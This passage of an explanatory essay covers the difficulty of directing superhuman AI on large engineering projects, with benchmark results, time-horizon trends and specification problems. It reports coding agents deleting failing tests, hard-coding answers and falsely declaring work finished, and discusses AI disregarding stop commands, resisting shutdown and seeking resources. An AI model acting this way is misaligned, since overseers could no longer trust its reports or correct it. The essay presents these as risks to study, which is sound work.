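# Directing superhuman AI systems on large engineering projects

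## What does it mean to direct a superhuman AI on a large engineering task?

To direct an AI system on an engineering project, people must be able to set its task, change or stop the work when plans change, and rely on the result being what they asked for. Controllability is the degree to which they can do these things. Engineers have long directed machines less capable than themselves and human contractors whose work other engineers could inspect. The problem changes when the system is better at the job than anyone who supervises it and the job is large, such as developing a vaccine, a power station or an operating system. A large engineering task has many interdependent parts that someone has to design, build and test, and nobody can write down every requirement at the start.

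The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were writing about directing superhuman AI years before any AI system could carry out a large engineering project. Since then, some developers have made superhuman engineering an explicit aim. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) describes a training method in which a single agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps, with little human input) plants bugs in real codebases and learns to repair them, without human-labelled examples. Its developers present the method as a first step toward "superintelligent software agents".

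### Superhuman compared with whom?

The older literature defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. Supervisors can lose control of a project long before a system reaches that level. Gholinejad compares an agent with the engineers responsible for the project, and considers it superhuman once they could not have produced its work, or could not check it line by line, in the time they have. By this definition, whether a system is superhuman depends on the team and the task.

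An AI system's work can exceed what its reviewers can check through depth, scope or speed. If the work is too deep, a reviewer can read a design change and still not be able to tell whether it is right. If the scope is too wide, each change touches more of the project than a reviewer can keep in mind. Speed requires no special intelligence, since an agent no better than its reviewers can produce more than they can read. Bostrom distinguished two of these cases in *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's definition of the first as a mind that does what a typical human mind does, only much faster. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* gives his definition of the second as a mind that is at least as fast as a person's and qualitatively much more intelligent.

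A small model of Gholinejad's shows how the three work together. Suppose an agent makes *r* changes a week and the team can read *c* of them. Each change relies on *k* pieces of project knowledge, such as an earlier decision or an agreement with another team, and each piece is out of date with probability *s*. A reviewer who reads a change built on stale knowledge catches it with probability *d*. The number that escape each week is then

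*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*] × [1 − *d* × min(1, *c*/*r*)].

With Gholinejad's illustrative values (*s* = 0.05, *k* = 5, *d* = 0.8) and a team that can read 100 changes a week, an agent that makes 100 changes in a week bases about 23 of them on something out of date, and four or five of those go uncaught. If it makes 1,000, about 226 are based on something out of date and about 208 of those go uncaught. Speed raises *r*, scope raises *k*, and depth lowers *d*. None of these values was measured, and a change based on a stale fact may still happen to be correct. But the arithmetic shows why speed alone is enough for an agent to make more changes than its supervisors can check.

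A team may be unable to check some parts of a project but easily check others. In Gholinejad's example, an agent's restructuring of a database may already exceed what the team can review while people still write or closely read every change to a pricing rule. The division is probably different in physical projects. Concrete takes the same time to set however capable the designer is, so an agent would get ahead of its reviewers in design well before it did in construction. A team can keep up by limiting its agents to the pace at which people can read, but it then loses much of the benefit of using them, and slowing them down does not help when the work is too difficult for the team to judge.

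### Genies and sovereigns

Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems by the kind of control people could hope to have over them, a scheme summarized in *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing goals that may reach far into the future. Grace points out that even an AI that held an ordinary office job and ran its own affairs would count as a sovereign.

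A company that orders a power station seems to want a genie, an AI that carries out commands. Bostrom doubted that a genie was the better choice if people can inspect a blueprint, because they could ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for the blueprint and build the thing themselves. They would lose some speed and convenience, but they could keep the system locked away from tools and materials. This advice depends on people being able to tell from a blueprint what the thing will do. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a transcript of a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in the Middle Ages the design of an air conditioner with a compressor. That person could study the complete drawing and still not know that it would cool a room, because it relies on physical laws that nobody had yet discovered. Builders who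 follow a blueprint they can't judge are still carrying out the system's plan, even if the system has no access to tools.

The difference between a genie and a sovereign is also small. Rather than take orders literally, a useful genie works out the intentions of its operator, the person or organisation that gives it orders and has authority over it. But a system that is very good at this could often predict the next order too, and would then have little reason to wait for it. An operator also cannot count on being able to stop a genie. Bostrom argues that a "stop" command helps when the system still treats new orders as binding, but that the system will disregard the command if completing the earlier order has become its final goal.

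### Why a system that takes orders might be safer

Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks order-taking systems are better to attempt first. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, defines them as systems that follow a series of human orders, each limited in scope. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and act across most fields.) A bounded amount of effort and resources must be enough to finish each task, and further work must not keep making the result more valuable. An order such as "build this bridge" can meet these conditions, unlike "make transport as good as possible."

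Yudkowsky favours task-directed AI partly because such a system can ask its user questions before and during the work, provided it recognises when something is ambiguous. Its tasks are also limited in space and time. Its builders can try to limit its powers to what the task requires, whereas a system with open-ended aims would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing a single task should be easier too. It is hard to explain "cure cancer" to a machine so that it kills no patients and causes no other harmful side effects (changes to the world that the task did not call for), but perhaps not as hard as explaining everything that people value. Yudkowsky describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

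The owner of a powerful system that does as it is told will always be tempted to misuse it. A system with aims of its own poses a different danger, and researchers now test for the two separately. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations that summer on frontier models from six companies, and distinguished harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which the model acts on its own motives.

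Asking has limits too. Grace observes that a genie can describe its plan in advance and the operator can still miss the flaw. The outcome is complicated, the description has to be short, and the system can only point out features it suspects might matter. A preview will not help much if the system does not know where it is wrong about what people want.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that task direction adds much safety. In an exchange that Arbital published with the entry, he proposes an altered genie that consults a person only occasionally. In the other cases where the original would consult someone, the altered genie predicts the person's answer and acts on it. If the original genie is safe, the altered one can fail catastrophically only through a bad prediction. Christiano expects bad predictions to cause mostly minor problems, since an AI can predict that people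 won't order their own deaths without a subtle understanding of human values. The original genie needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical, especially when the humans need advice from other AI systems that are also waiting for instructions.

Yudkowsky argues that some parts of what people want are far easier to teach than others. A cautious genie could make a burrito, minimize needless effects and report any large ones it foresaw, without being able to predict what humanity would think of AI-made burritos in the long run. He thinks there is a better than even chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie. He also suspects that a system searching for proposals a person would approve might find a fatal one that the person would approve by mistake.

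Christiano's point about cost matters most on large projects. A power station involves many thousands of decisions, and no operator will answer a question about each, so any usable system will guess at most of them. Yudkowsky's approach still has the advantage that the system guesses what this operator meant by this order, which is a narrower question than what would be best for everyone. But it is narrower only if a system can learn to avoid needless side effects without first learning most of what people care about, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it can.

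### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky's test case for directing a superhuman AI is to have it put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not necessarily the molecular level, and do nothing else. He told Harris, in the MIRI transcript, that he chose this task because it would force the system to invent new biotechnology, is clearly physically possible, and raises no deep moral question. He thinks getting an AI to do it would involve at least 90% of the work of alignment.

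It is also a large engineering task. In an online discussion of how people might do it unaided, one participant proposed obtaining genetically identical ovules, growing them into fruit away from the parent plant, cutting the strawberry genome down to the minimum, and debugging the growing process until it produced the same fruit every time. The participant guessed that this would take a thousand researchers a hundred years. Another objected that tiny differences would grow as the cells divided, so something would have to steer the cells throughout.

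In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, reads each part of the order as a different test. The demand for matching cells tests capability, since a weak system will fail it. If the system copies a strawberry rather than doing something else, that shows its makers can direct it. If it then does nothing more, that shows either that it is corrigible, meaning willing to let its operators correct, redirect or shut it down, or that it has a very fine grasp of what people mean by inaction.

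A system can pass any of these tests and fail the others. Making two strawberries that differ under the microscope is a failure of capability, the least worrying kind, while making two perfectly matched plastic strawberries is a failure of direction. In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky (2016) separates the problem of getting across which thing one wants from the problem of ensuring that the system does not mug someone for a strawberry. One way to get the concept across is to show the system examples that people have sorted into strawberries and other things. The system may instead pick up on some feature of how the examples are presented, which is the problem that the title of a companion piece, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), refers to.

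A system may not stop even after it has made the strawberries perfectly. If its only goal is to maximize the probability that two strawberries are on a plate, it has a reason to do anything that raises that probability even slightly, including things the order didn't ask for. In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky's examples are building further superintelligences to help, preventing anyone from switching the system off, and putting giant fortresses around the plate.

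Critics have called it unnatural to ask an AI to copy a strawberry and then stop. One argument is that training builds habits of thought that fire in certain situations, so whatever led a system to make one strawberry would tend to lead it to make another. No known intelligence has a single small aim and then stops, but plenty of people care about dogs, so an AI that fills the future with dogs might be much easier to build than one that does this task. A second argument is that a well-aligned system might refuse. Nearly two people die every second. To pass the test, a system that cared about them and could invent new biotechnology would have to do nothing to help. If good values can make a system fail the test, the test may be harder than the problem people actually need to solve.

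Others object that "nothing else" has no clear boundary, since the atoms and electricity must come from somewhere. Defenders reply that people could fill a room with supplies, or a football stadium if needed, and require only that the system not deliberately steer the world outside. One critic would replace the strawberry task with having a robot enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. That is easier to check, but a fairly weak system could do it and anyone could watch it work, so it leaves out the difficulty the strawberry task is meant to show.

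The complaint about unnatural goals is somewhat weaker in engineering. The operator needs an AI with a lasting disposition to follow orders, and making two strawberries can be one of those orders rather than the AI's only goal. The point about refusal carries over better. Nobody could plan a bridge with a contractor's AI that diverted the steel to a worthier cause, even if its values were admirable. One researcher who replied to Soares would drop the approach for a related reason. The researcher argues that corrigibility is not a natural property and that nobody has defined it well, so it would be easier to have the system learn its user's preferences directly.

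### Specifying, obeying and checking

The abilities that make such a system useful also make it dangerous. An AI that can design living tissue cell by cell could probably design a pathogen. Soares expects that some system will eventually master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the entire world more or less on its own. Such a system could do great harm by misreading its instructions, by understanding but disregarding them, or by handing over work with faults it had hidden. It could do this without malice, because staying switched on and gathering resources, which theorists call instrumental goals, are useful for almost any goal.

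People who want to direct a superhuman system therefore have three problems. They need to specify what the finished work must and must not do, completely enough that a very capable system cannot follow the wording while defeating its purpose. They need to get the system to obey their orders through months of work, including an order to stop. They also need to check whether the result is right when nobody on the team could have produced it.

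Progress on one of them does not settle the others. An obedient system given a bad specification will build the wrong thing. A flawless inspection of the finished plant cannot prevent harm done during construction. An honest, obedient system can still make a mistake that no supervisor can see. Even formal verification, a computer-checked proof that work satisfies its specification, does not show that the specification was what anyone wanted.

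## How large a project can AI systems complete today, and how much human direction do they need?

How urgent these three problems are depends partly on how much AI systems can already build. Agents can now finish some programs that would take a skilled engineer several weeks, if someone supplies an exact test of whether the program is correct. When the requirements are looser, people still often step in, even on tasks that would take a person only a few hours.

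### Rebuilding whole programs

The research group Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original on any input and see the output, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in June, it estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the hardest of them would take an engineer weeks to months to rebuild without AI.

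The agent's version must print exactly what the original prints on hundreds or thousands of tests, and one wrong answer fails the task. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that an agent cannot pass by storing the expected answers in a table. It also scores the finished code in a separate environment, where the original program is absent and the agent cannot interfere. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

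Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. It worked alone for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a little-used command for date annotations. Under the benchmark's rule, this counts as a failure, though Epoch AI reasonably describes the program as near-perfect.

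Project size is still the main obstacle. At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model could rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest. An agent worked on one of the largest for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600, presumably without success. Failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%. Developers have released stronger models since June, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

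Whenever the agents were unsure what the program should do, they could run the original and see. Few engineering projects offer this advantage, because a company that orders something new has no finished copy to compare it with. MirrorCode therefore measures how much an agent can build once somebody has already specified what the program should do. The agents may also have seen some of the programs in training, because the code is public. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed at others they seemed to remember, so memory probably does not explain most of the results.

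### Building a game from a written brief

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework intended to get agents to build software from high-level requirements and keep improving it. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and tests. The framework runs an existing harness in a loop, with the same model in three roles. A planner chooses a small set of changes, a developer makes them, and a tester examines the result. Only the developer can alter the code. The tester works on a frozen copy and must cite evidence, such as a screenshot or a recorded run, before it marks a requirement as met. Its report goes to the planner for the next loop.

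Yan and colleagues compared one ordinary pass with three loops on three benchmarks. Agents build small games from a description in GameCraft-Bench and do a mix of building, performance and research tasks in FrontierSWE. In ProgramBench, they rebuild existing programs, much as in MirrorCode.

| Harness and model | GameCraft-Bench (score out of 100) | FrontierSWE (mean reward) | ProgramBench (% of hidden tests passed) |
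|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 60.4 → 66.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 45.3 → 57.6 |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 35.8 → 52.7 |

Extra attempts explain only part of the gain. With three ordinary passes, GPT-5.5 reached 58.2 on GameCraft-Bench, 13 points below its score after three loops. The three-loop score fell by six to eight points when Yan and colleagues froze the first plan, withheld the test evidence from the planner, or made the developer start from an empty folder in every loop. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping a record of what went wrong and acting on it.

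The gains were uneven. On FrontierSWE, GPT-5.5's average reward rose from 0.17 to 0.45 on performance tasks but only from 0.21 to 0.30 on building tasks. Its "dominance" rose from 27% to 73% over ten loops, but dominance measures how often one version of the work beat another, not the share of tasks solved. Each score comes from a single run per task, so small differences may be noise.

In a longer test, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol build a first-person shooter from an empty folder and a requirements document. The document specified a five-minute bomb-defusal mission with two points to capture, 18 enemies, a three-stage defusal and separate endings for success and failure. Over several days and more than 70 loops, the system produced a playable game with a story, combat and sound. People stepped in during the run only to restore network or API access, but beforehand they had supplied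 tools for operating the game engine and for finding or generating artwork, as well as written guidance on visual style and testing.

By the 70th loop, the tester had recorded 81 issues and the system had closed 65 of them. Seventeen had come back after a fix because a later change broke something that used to work. These counts include only the issues that the system's own tester found. The mission is small compared with a commercial game, but the agents had no finished copy to imitate and nobody corrected them along the way.

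### Time horizons

METR compares models across many tasks by measuring each task's difficulty as the time human experts take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates this horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running the model six times on each, and fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

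An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an employee who already knows the project. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they contain all the information needed, and a program can score the answers, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do a day's work in any job.

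By the spring of 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just five of those. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

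The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the November result, "a working week" could mean anything from about two days to a little over two weeks. Doublings also don't always represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

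Models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Still, a large engineering task requires many such judgments, such as which tests would show that a part is safe.

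Ordinary work inside a company is also harder than METR's tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from OpenAI's November figures that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The 46% figure is much lower than a horizon of a working week would suggest. The two measurements differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably comes from what METR's tasks leave out, such as an unfamiliar codebase, earlier conversations, and goals that no program can score.

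### Who decides what

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, divide decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

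People who knew the subject better could hand over more work. One instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices' sessions reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. The rate was 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above, even when Anthropic compared only sessions of similar kind and value. When something went wrong, novices abandoned 19% of sessions and everyone else 5% to 7%. A working knowledge of the problem brought most of the benefit, and writing code for a living mattered little. This may be a bad sign for directing superhuman systems, because their operators could be in the novice's position however much they know by human standards.

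A typical session had only about four exchanges, so these were not large projects. Anthropic left out use without a person present, which it says makes up a substantial share of activity, so across all use people probably make a smaller proportion of the decisions than these figures suggest.

OpenAI's figures come from its own research staff, who give agents longer tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistook these hours for the agents' own running time, which would make the tasks considerably larger than they were. Researchers may intervene to add a fact or because plans have changed, and not only because the agent is failing.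 But OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time, not output. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

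### How errors compound

An occasional correction can make a big difference to a long project, because small errors add up. Suppose a project has *n* steps, each step depends on the ones before it, and each has the same independent probability *p* of being right. The chance that every step is right is *p*^*n*. With 1,000 steps at 99.9% reliability,

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

so the project comes out without a fault about 37% of the time. Doubling the number of steps squares the probability, which brings it down to about 14%. At 99% reliability per step, a thousand-step project would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

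Now suppose that someone catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors before later steps build on them. The chance of a faultless project becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]^*n*.

If each step of a 1,000-step project has a 0.1% chance of error, the project has about a 37% chance of finishing without an uncaught error when nobody checks the work. Catching nine errors in ten raises that chance to 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. This has the same effect as cutting the error rate per step tenfold, so the project could grow to 10,000 steps before the chance fell back to 37%.

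Real errors are not independent. METR ran OpenAI's older GPT-5 six times on each of a set of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is near the model's limit. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If each run were a separate coin toss, only about one task in 64 would end in six successes. Failure evidently depends a great deal on the task, so running the model again will often produce the same failure.

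When errors cluster, the simple formula can underestimate the chance of a faultless project. Suppose the only error is a misunderstanding that spoils every step of one project in a thousand. Each step would be 99.9% reliable on average, and 99.9% of projects would be faultless. But clustering also makes repair harder. A tester that runs on the same model as the developer, as in Harness-of-Harness, may misread the requirements in the same way. If half of all errors came from shared misreadings that the tester never caught, and it caught nine in ten of the others, the chance of a faultless thousand-step project would drop from 90% to 58%.

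The formula also assumes that a step stays correct once it is done correctly, but later changes to the shooter game undid 17 earlier repairs. It counts a project as a failure if anything is wrong, even though a copy of gotree with one faulty command is still useful. A single error can matter much more in other projects, since one wrong load calculation could bring down a bridge.

### Do long runs fail without anyone noticing?

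Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026) that most reports of agents working unattended for days are mistaken because the agents failed and nobody noticed, which he calls "silent failing". Coding agents often declare a failed task finished, and the next task then builds on the fault. Some delete failing tests, remove tests from the build, or write the expected answer into the code so that a test passes.

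Gorman's main evidence comes from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. If the tests still pass, they would probably miss accidental bugs too. He writes that mutation testing usually reveals a high chance that code from long autonomous runs is broken without its owners knowing. He also cites long experiments by people at Cursor and Claude Code, which he says produced a web browser and a C compiler that did not work. He thinks there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long-run autonomy, and that there are growing reasons to doubt that similar technology will ever achieve it.

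MirrorCode scores agents on tests they never see, so they cannot delete the tests, and hard-coding expected answers does not help with new inputs. Models have passed every test on many of the programs under these conditions, so long unattended runs do sometimes produce working software. Such runs are still well short of reliable, with a best score of 56% at launch and no success on the largest programs. Gorman's post gives no test results for the browser or the compiler, so "did not work" could mean that a program never starts or that it fails on rare inputs.

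The Harness-of-Harness results support both sides. Yan and colleagues scored the finished work with tests whose results the agents never saw, so the measured improvements did not depend on the agents' own assessments. But after three loops of planning, coding and testing, the best ProgramBench result still failed a third of these hidden tests. Someone relying only on the system's own test reports might not have known about those failures.

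Gorman's forecast is harder to reconcile with the pace of improvement, although that depends on how reliable the work has to be. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. If errors struck at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, but it has not measured the 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks. An operator who needs work to be right nearly every time should therefore expect to wait longer than the headline figures suggest, or to pay for independent tests. Failures are most likely to go unnoticed when the agent writes the only tests.

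### How much of this applies to physical engineering?

Very little of the evidence concerns physical engineering. Nearly all the long projects are in software, apart from those in formal mathematics. METR has found that time horizons are growing similarly in other fields, but expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The methods that make long software runs possible depend on being able to repeat work quickly and easily. An agent in MirrorCode can run the original program as often as it needs to, and Harness-of-Harness can return to an earlier version of the code after a bad change. Engineers designing a bridge can test and revise it in a similar way in simulation, to the extent that the simulation is accurate. Once construction starts, a trial can take weeks and use up materials, and builders can't easily return to an earlier stage. *c*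 in the formula above probably falls, because people find fewer of the errors before later work rests on them, and each error they miss takes more time and material to fix. The software results are therefore a better guide to how agents will do at design and simulation than to how they will do at building.

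## Why is it hard to say exactly what a large project should achieve?

An agent that rebuilds an existing program can run the original to check what is right. For something new, there is only a specification, and the people who write it always leave things out. Some requirements seem too obvious to write down, and others concern choices that nobody foresees. For example, a survey may find soft ground under half the site, and someone then has to decide whether a quieter plant for the neighbours is worth a year's delay.

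In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish two reasons for the gaps. Designers may not know enough about the world, which is empirical uncertainty. They may also lack the time to state exactly what they want, so they do not know which of the many possible specifications expresses their preferences. Marklund and colleagues call this specification uncertainty, and assume that people could eliminate it if they had long enough. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because someone who has never had to choose between noise and delay may have no preference to write down until the choice comes up.

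### A cheap power plant

Suppose a company orders a nuclear power plant that delivers 1,000 megawatts at the lowest possible cost per megawatt-hour. Its engineers take for granted that the reactor must stay cool if the grid fails, so nobody writes that down. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and pumps have to carry that heat away. Backup generators for the pumps cost money and produce nothing to sell, so a design without them meets the order better. That plant would run normally until a long power cut, when the pumps would stop and the reactor would overheat.

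A human contractor would probably include the generators anyway, out of training, habit or fear of the regulator. A system that searches widely for the cheapest design is more likely to drop them, and the risk grows as it considers more designs. Suppose one in ten possible designs lacks backup cooling. Costs are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of $60 per megawatt-hour for designs with backup cooling, $55 for those without it, and a standard deviation of $5 in each.

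| Designs considered | How common they are | Share without backup cooling |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 10% |
| Under $50 | 1 in 28 | 44% |
| Under $45 | 1 in 290 | 65% |
| Under $40 | 1 in 6,100 | 83% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern appears whenever an unstated requirement costs money to meet. The better a system is at finding cheap designs, the more likely it is to save money by leaving out something the operator wanted but did not mention.

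The company can add a requirement for backup cooling, but the search will then exploit something else the specification omits. Critics raised this problem when someone proposed specifying a fusion plant as something that takes in water and puts out electricity and helium. A battery and a leaking balloon would also supply electricity and helium. Adding a limit on leaked radiation would still leave out toxic chemicals, waste heat and interference from the magnets.

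Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an operator would have to supply before it was safe to let a very capable system loose on an objective. They consider objectives that score only the outcome and ignore how the system got there. The designer has true preferences *r*\* and sends a message of *k* bits about them, from which the system builds an approximate objective *r̂*. The message must satisfy

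*k* ≥ *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*),

where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much the approximate objective reveals about the true preferences. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, can distinguish at most about a million possible objectives. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take a prohibitively large number of bits. The result covers objectives that a system learns from human feedback as well as ones that people write by hand.

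In one example, a coding agent maintains the software that manages an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does today. If it acts at random, it will probably cause a few minor problems at worst. Even getting a change accepted takes skill, so only a competent agent with the wrong objective can do great damage.

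The proof assumes that the objective stays fixed and that the system maximizes it with full knowledge of its environment. Operators of a real project can revise an order halfway through, if the system lets them. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount makes its work valuable as well as safe, although an operator who wants superhuman engineering would have to give up some of that capability. Current AI models have also learned a lot about what people want from a power plant, and most would probably mention backup cooling if asked what was missing from the order.

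But somebody has to think to ask. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner puts the plans online. The design is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have said so if asked, but the owner never thought to ask, and nobody can take back the plans.

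One reader replied that this is a story about dangerous technology spreading, not about an AI failing to do what its user meant. The reader is right about who would set off the bomb, but the owner would not have wanted the design had they known, so the request was incomplete in the same way as the power company's. Wentworth argues that leaving a hazard to users creates a new risk every time someone uses the system, while designers who deal with it in advance take the risk only once. He therefore wants the system itself to have a model of what people want. Another reader replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous tools, and thought AI could help continue the trend.

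### Just paint the cars pink

In a simpler problem similar to Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, an AI system is told to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists ways the system might get this wrong. It might paint everything in sight to avoid missing a car, or use white paint and pink lighting because white paint is cheaper. It might choose a poisonous paint, run over someone standing in the way, or build self-replicating painting machines that carry on after the last car. An "abort" button would have to stop those machines as well as the system that built them.

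Some proposed research concerns how a system should interpret examples. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, "odd numbers" fits, but so does the more conservative "odd numbers from 3 to 19". A system that preferred the conservative reading would produce things much like those it had already seen. It could also prefer familiar plans, such as cooking a burrito rather than making it with nanotechnology. This conservatism would have saved the power plant, because the examples would all have had backup generators. But it would also rule out most of the unfamiliar designs that anyone would want a superhuman engineer for.

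Alternatively, the system could notice that its examples are ambiguous and ask about them. Suppose every photograph of a camouflaged tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an empty forest on a cloudy one. A system that learns from them should recognize that "tanks" and "sunshine" both fit the examples and ask which was meant. Christiano describes a real robot that learned the wrong interpretation of its examples. Researchers had shown it how to put a block into a slot and trained it to recognize success through its cameras. The robot then held the block where it appeared to be in the slot but was actually some way off. The researchers apparently fixed this by adding information about the position of the robot's joints.

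Christiano would have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the system learn from the rejections, rather than solve these problems one at a time, because learning has worked better in the past than writing rules by hand. Yudkowsky worries that a system could seem to have learned the concept perfectly because the test problems resembled the training problems, even though nobody had tested it on the case that mattered. Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from data, which favours Christiano. Yudkowsky's concern remains unsettled because nobody has yet given an AI a task on the scale he had in mind.

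### Penalizing large effects

An operator who cannot list every bad effect might try to discourage all big effects, in the hope that "big" is easier to define than "bad". A careless definition of "big" would create new problems. Arbital's examples are a system that freezes everything within reach so that nothing changes, one that edits people's brains to stop them noticing the pink cars, and one that cancels out the benefits of its own work.

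Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose measuring an effect by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Spilled paint interferes with any goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine interferes with any goal that needs the machine. Avoiding such effects should also preserve the agent's ability to do what the operator really wanted, even if nobody has described it correctly yet.

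In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent its main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

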